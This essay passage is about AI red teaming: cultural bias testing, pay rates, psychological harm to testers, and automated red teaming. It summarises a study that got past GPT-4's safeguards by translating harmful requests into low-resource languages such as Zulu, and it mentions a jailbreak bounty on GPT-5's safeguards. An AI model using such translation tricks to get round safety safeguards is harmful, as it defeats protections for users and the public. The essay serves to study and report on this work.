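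Singapore's government ran a more focused exercise in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had helped organize the DEF CON event. It brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and more than 300 people took part online. They looked for cultural bias in four models, in English and in their own languages. They found stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and nationality that tests designed in the West could easily miss, and the models' safeguards worked less well in the regional languages. These results are a good reason to test in Thai or Vietnamese. But again, no team of outsiders attempted the same task, so we can't tell how much the testers' own backgrounds contributed.

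Testers don't always need to speak a language to find a serious weakness in how a model handles it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, a 2023 paper, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues used machine translation to put 520 harmful requests to GPT-4 in various languages. In English, fewer than 1% got past its safeguards. When they tried several languages with little text available online, such as Zulu, 79% of the requests succeeded in at least one of them. A native speaker would still be better placed to judge whether an answer was insulting or just clumsy. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the percentages may be very different for current models.

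There is better evidence that people *judge* the same output differently. For a 2023 dataset called DICES, Google researchers had 123 Americans rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and later analysis linked some of the disagreement to combinations of race and gender. In a 2024 study called STAR, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 8,360 conversations from 225 red teamers. When an attack targeted a particular demographic group, raters from that group were more likely than other raters to say that the model had broken the rules.

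Such differences matter because someone has to decide whether an attack succeeded. If every rater comes from the same background, a company may record an insult as harmless and never fix the problem. But demographic categories are a crude guide to people's judgment, which also depends on their beliefs. For the 2022 paper *Annotators with Attitudes*, Maarten Sap and colleagues surveyed 641 Americans about social media posts and found that those who scored higher on a scale of racist attitudes were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic.

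None of this establishes that diverse teams find more flaws. To test that, researchers would have to give mixed and uniform teams the same model, task and time, then have the same panel judge the results. They would also have to account for large differences between individuals. In Anthropic's early experiment with crowdworkers, about 50 of the 324 participants produced about 80% of the nearly 39,000 attacks. Even a balanced group's results could therefore mostly reflect the ideas of its few most active members.

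### Who benefits from inclusion?

Even if diverse teams do find more problems, the people recruited for their backgrounds may gain little from taking part. In the 2024 paper *Provocation: Who benefits from "inclusion" in Generative AI?*, Samantha Dalal, Siobhan Mackenzie Hall and Nari Johnson argue that developers ask members of marginalized groups to help evaluate AI systems without being explicit about what those people stand to gain or lose. A company can get a better product and a reputation for listening, while the participants give their time and knowledge for little or no pay.

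The paper supports this with an imagined case based on its authors' experience as AI researchers, so it can't show how often such exploitation happens. The concern is still reasonable, since DEF CON's participants were volunteers testing the products of some of the world's richest companies. Matching testers to harms aimed at their own group makes sense if they judge those harms best, but it also exposes them to the material most likely to hurt them, as when managers assign sexual content to women.

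Organizers could avoid much of this by paying participants as experts and telling them beforehand who will use the findings. They could also let participants help choose what to test, refuse particular material and publish their own account of the results. The hardest promise to obtain would be that the company will fix the problems they find or explain why it hasn't. Some participants may not want the system improved. Communities that object to a surveillance tool, for example, gain nothing by helping it recognize their faces more accurately, and they have no way to say so if organizers only ask how to improve it.

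## What does the work pay, and what does it do to people?

Volunteers at events such as DEF CON test AI without pay. Some contractors earn more than $100 an hour, but usually without job security. Paid or not, a red teamer may spend hours getting a model to produce racist abuse or scenes of torture.

### Who earns what

The best recent figures come from adverts for contract work. Mercor recruits contractors for AI labs, and its March advert, *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026), offered red teamers in the US, Britain and Canada $50 to $111 an hour. Mercor's *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026), posted on a Canadian job board in August for speakers of English and Swedish, offered $48 to $62, without specifying US or Canadian dollars. Its undated *AI Safety Red Teamer* offers $70 to $84 to people with a degree and at least five years' relevant experience. In November 2025, Trajectory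 Labs advertised a two-month contract at $50 to $80 an hour.

These are good rates, but the work may not last. Mercor hires red teamers as independent contractors and can end a project early. Someone working 40 hours a week at Trajectory Labs for the full two months would earn roughly $17,000 to $28,000, then need another contract. Adverts also show only what a company offers, and most testers may get less than the top rate.

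Crowdworkers earn much less. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's early models got $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. At two sets an hour, they earned $15 to $19 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $15. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which covers the same workforce, notes that payment by the task encouraged quicker conversations. Paying this way also gives workers a reason not to take a break after something upsetting.

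Bug bounties pay only for success. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that could beat all ten parts of its test of GPT-5's biological and chemical safeguards. Such prizes don't convert reliably into an hourly rate, because nobody counts the hours of the people who win nothing.

Salaried staff have the most secure jobs, but many of them red-team alongside engineering, legal or policy work, so it is hard to tell from their salaries what red teaming is worth. Outside experts sometimes get no money. Gillespie and colleagues write that companies have compensated them in "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights" (API credits pay for use of the company's models).

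The most notorious pay figures in the AI industry are for data labelling, in which workers sort and rate material but don't attack the model. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers took home less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. A 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, found median pay of $15 an hour. Neither figure is a rate for red teaming, though the same person may do both kinds of work. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or red team content. Five of the nine red teamers also moderated or labelled content.

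### Playing the abuser

A content moderator decides whether to remove what other people have posted, while a red teamer has to get a model to produce harmful material. That can mean playing a harasser or a terrorist, working out what that person would ask for, and talking the model into providing it. The tester then records the result, judges how harmful it is and starts again. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this repeated cycle of simulating a malicious user, anticipating harms and documenting them "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us*.

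Some of the work happens before testers talk to a chatbot. One person told Zhang and colleagues about reading white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers talk, then sharing that language with the team. Other testers take the role of the victim. The psychologist posing as a teenager, for example, would succeed each time the chatbot gave her dangerous advice.

Pendse and colleagues argue that this can cause moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral code. Psychologists developed the idea to explain soldiers' suffering. In a January 2024 *Boston Globe* article about their own red teaming, the philosopher Evan Selinger and the lawyer Brenda Leong suggested a motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A red teamer who hates racism might spend an afternoon producing it, discover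 a talent for it and start to wonder what kind of person they are.

Pendse and colleagues argue that abusing a machine can harm testers even when they know it's a machine. They cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she got answers wrong. The volunteers knew she wasn't real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress, though weaker ones when they could communicate with her only by text.

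This shows that pretend cruelty can be stressful at the time, but not that it causes lasting shame. The paper's other comparisons have a different weakness, because they involve people who really did kill. Veterans who killed in war have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers allow for how much violence they saw, and slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of distress. Red teamers can also tell themselves that their work is meant to protect someone, which should help if the company fixes what they find.

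### What researchers have found

The most direct measurements come from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Its 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on. Each had 45 minutes to get a chatbot such as ChatGPT to express that prejudice, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after. The session took two to two and a half hours in total and paid $38.

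Distress and negative emotions rose by about one standard deviation, which psychologists consider a large effect. The participants' self-esteem did not fall, but they came away thinking that other people saw their group less favorably. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a fear that their future would turn out badly. One participant said a chatbot's insults were hard to dismiss because the chatbot had learned from society at large. But 14 of the 20 thought 45 minutes was too short, and some were proud of exposing the bias.

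Kim and colleagues can't say how long the distress lasted, because participants answered the second set of questions straight after the task. They also had no comparison group that read the same insults without having to provoke them, so they can't say how much of the harm came from playing a bigot. The role may have done some harm by itself, since one participant whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed that he had kept trying to make the chatbot agree that people like him were inferior. An unscreened group might have been more distressed, because the researchers had turned away seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma. Most red teamers don't spend their time provoking insults about themselves, so their work might be less distressing.

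Zhang and colleagues asked about longer-term effects in their survey and in 22 interviews in the summer of 2023. Some people described guilt and intrusive thoughts outside working hours, and one said the work was "scarring [their] brain for money". The researchers also found that people who were better at red teaming a model could feel worse about themselves. But only seven of the interviewees did any red teaming. Among all survey respondents, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, and average sleep quality was between fair and good. In later workshops, moral injury was among the three of eleven challenges that participants were least inclined to recognize, although only one of the 14 participants called themselves an AI tester.

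Pendse and colleagues cite this survey, along with press accounts, when they write that red teamers report nightmares and symptoms of PTSD. The survey is weak support for that, since most respondents were moderators or labellers. The research is also less independent than it looks, because Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote the papers by Zhang, Pendse and Gillespie and their colleagues.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that staff "have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Red teams were often small and junior. One consisted of four part-time interns, and another had six junior testers facing 17 senior engineers on the blue team, which defends the system.

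Some managers didn't want the red team to succeed. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was hinting that the testers should let the blue team win. Another said that furious leaders ordered his team to stop after it found a serious flaw in a weather system. Ren and colleagues treat this mainly as a threat to the quality of the testing, but it could also make moral injury more likely. Testers who write abuse all day can justify it as a way to get the model fixed, but not if the company doesn't want to know about the flaws.

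The interviews also suggest that managers moved sexual content to women. One of the two women interviewed said that men who disliked checking AI-generated pornography had left or moved to other tasks, and that managers then gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is mainly one person's account, so it can't show how common the practice is.

Selinger and Leong's article is more vivid than any of the studies. They described a violent image that they expected to remember "for way too long" and said the work takes "a deep emotional toll". The two may not be typical, since they felt strongly enough to write for a newspaper.

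Anthropic's results were much more positive. Ganguli and colleagues concluded from surveys and informal feedback that their crowdworkers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. There is reason for caution, because Anthropic was both paying the workers and asking how they felt, anyone who hated the task could stop taking it, and the models produced only text. Still, the difference from the Korean results makes sense, since Anthropic let people choose topics they could tolerate, whereas Kim and colleagues asked their participants to target a sensitive subject.

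The evidence on content moderators is much better. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 moderators working for international contractors and a smaller US group. About 26% in each group scored high enough for a probable diagnosis of PTSD, and 42% to 49% for depression. In the US group, moderators were eight times as likely as data labellers and tech-support workers to have a current mood disorder.

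These percentages can't be applied to red teamers. The red teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with potentially harmful content, while most of the whole sample spent 30 to 40. But red teamers also had to help create the content, and nobody has measured the net effect of these two differences.

### Protecting testers

The simplest protections are to warn people what they will see and let them refuse it. Anthropic did both with its crowdworkers, and Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. But a participant in Zhang and colleagues' workshops called the advert for a job on their own team "absurdly vague". Mercor has advertised red-teaming work whose pay may depend partly on how sensitive the material is, so a contractor who refuses the worst projects could miss out on the best-paid ones.

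Employers can also limit hours or rotate people between projects. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, which also covered moderators and labellers, people who worked with harmful content for longer stretches slept worse, though this is only a correlation. Gauthier and colleagues found that a poor workplace culture was associated with worse depression, so shorter shifts may achieve little under a bad manager. Employers can also supply ready-made prompts, as one red teamer found it reassuring to send prompts that somebody else had written.

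Pendse and colleagues borrow a less familiar idea from theatre, where actors "de-role" after playing a disturbing character. They mark the end of the performance, for example by moving to another room, and remind themselves who they are. A red teamer working from home might keep a separate computer profile for attacks, or imagine the malicious user as a different person at the next desk. These techniques are easy and sound sensible, but the paper offers no evidence that they work for red teamers.

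The evidence for support from colleagues is slightly better. Pendse et al. cite a study in which moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed. Distress was also lower where mental health services were available, but using them made no significant difference. The people who use these services may be the ones who feel worst, so this result doesn't prove that the services are useless.

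Many workers don't use the help available. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. Moderators in other studies worried that counsellors would report to their employer or be traumatized by what they heard. Gillespie and colleagues therefore warn organizers not to conclude that an event was safe because nobody visited the therapist.

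Confidentiality agreements make it harder for testers to support each other. They usually cover the flaws a tester finds, and it is difficult to explain a bad day without mentioning what the model produced. Pendse and colleagues think the agreements may not cover feelings, which would let red teamers from different companies meet to talk about theirs. But a contractor whose project can end at any time may not want to risk a breach. The agreements also make it harder for testers to campaign together for better conditions, and for newcomers to find out what the job is like.

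Contractors on short projects often have no health insurance from the company and lose any counselling when the project ends. One person told Zhang and colleagues that even during a project, well-being sessions "are not for vendors", meaning staff supplied by outside firms. Pendse and colleagues suggest an organization like SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, whose members can qualify for health insurance through their total earnings or days of work. *Who Sees the Dark for AI?*, an opinion essay about moderators and data workers, argues that care should continue after the contract ends. It also calls for companies to state, in the documents they publish about their models, how long workers spent viewing dangerous material and whether they could refuse. That would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to break a confidentiality agreement.

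### Will automation solve the problem?

Automated red teaming, in which one AI system attacks another, can spare people some of the work of playing the abuser, since a program can try thousands of prompts without anyone having to think them up. Ren and colleagues found that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on them, often because the tools were inaccurate or didn't fit their needs. AI has improved a lot since then, so some of those complaints are probably out of date.

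A harder problem is that someone still has to decide what counts as harmful. One of the Chinese testers pointed out that automated labelling tools learn from examples people have labelled, so building the tools exposes workers to the material the tools are meant to spare them. The need for human labelling should shrink as models get better at judging harm, but a company would still want people to check disputed cases and new kinds of abuse.

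Gillespie and colleagues reply that automation may make the remaining workers less visible and draw money away from their care. Pendse and colleagues add that these workers could be left with more extreme material, because the machines would handle the familiar kinds. These are predictions, and a company could instead use the savings to give its remaining testers shorter shifts and better care. But testers on a smaller team would have fewer colleagues to talk to, and talking to colleagues is one of the few protections supported by any evidence.
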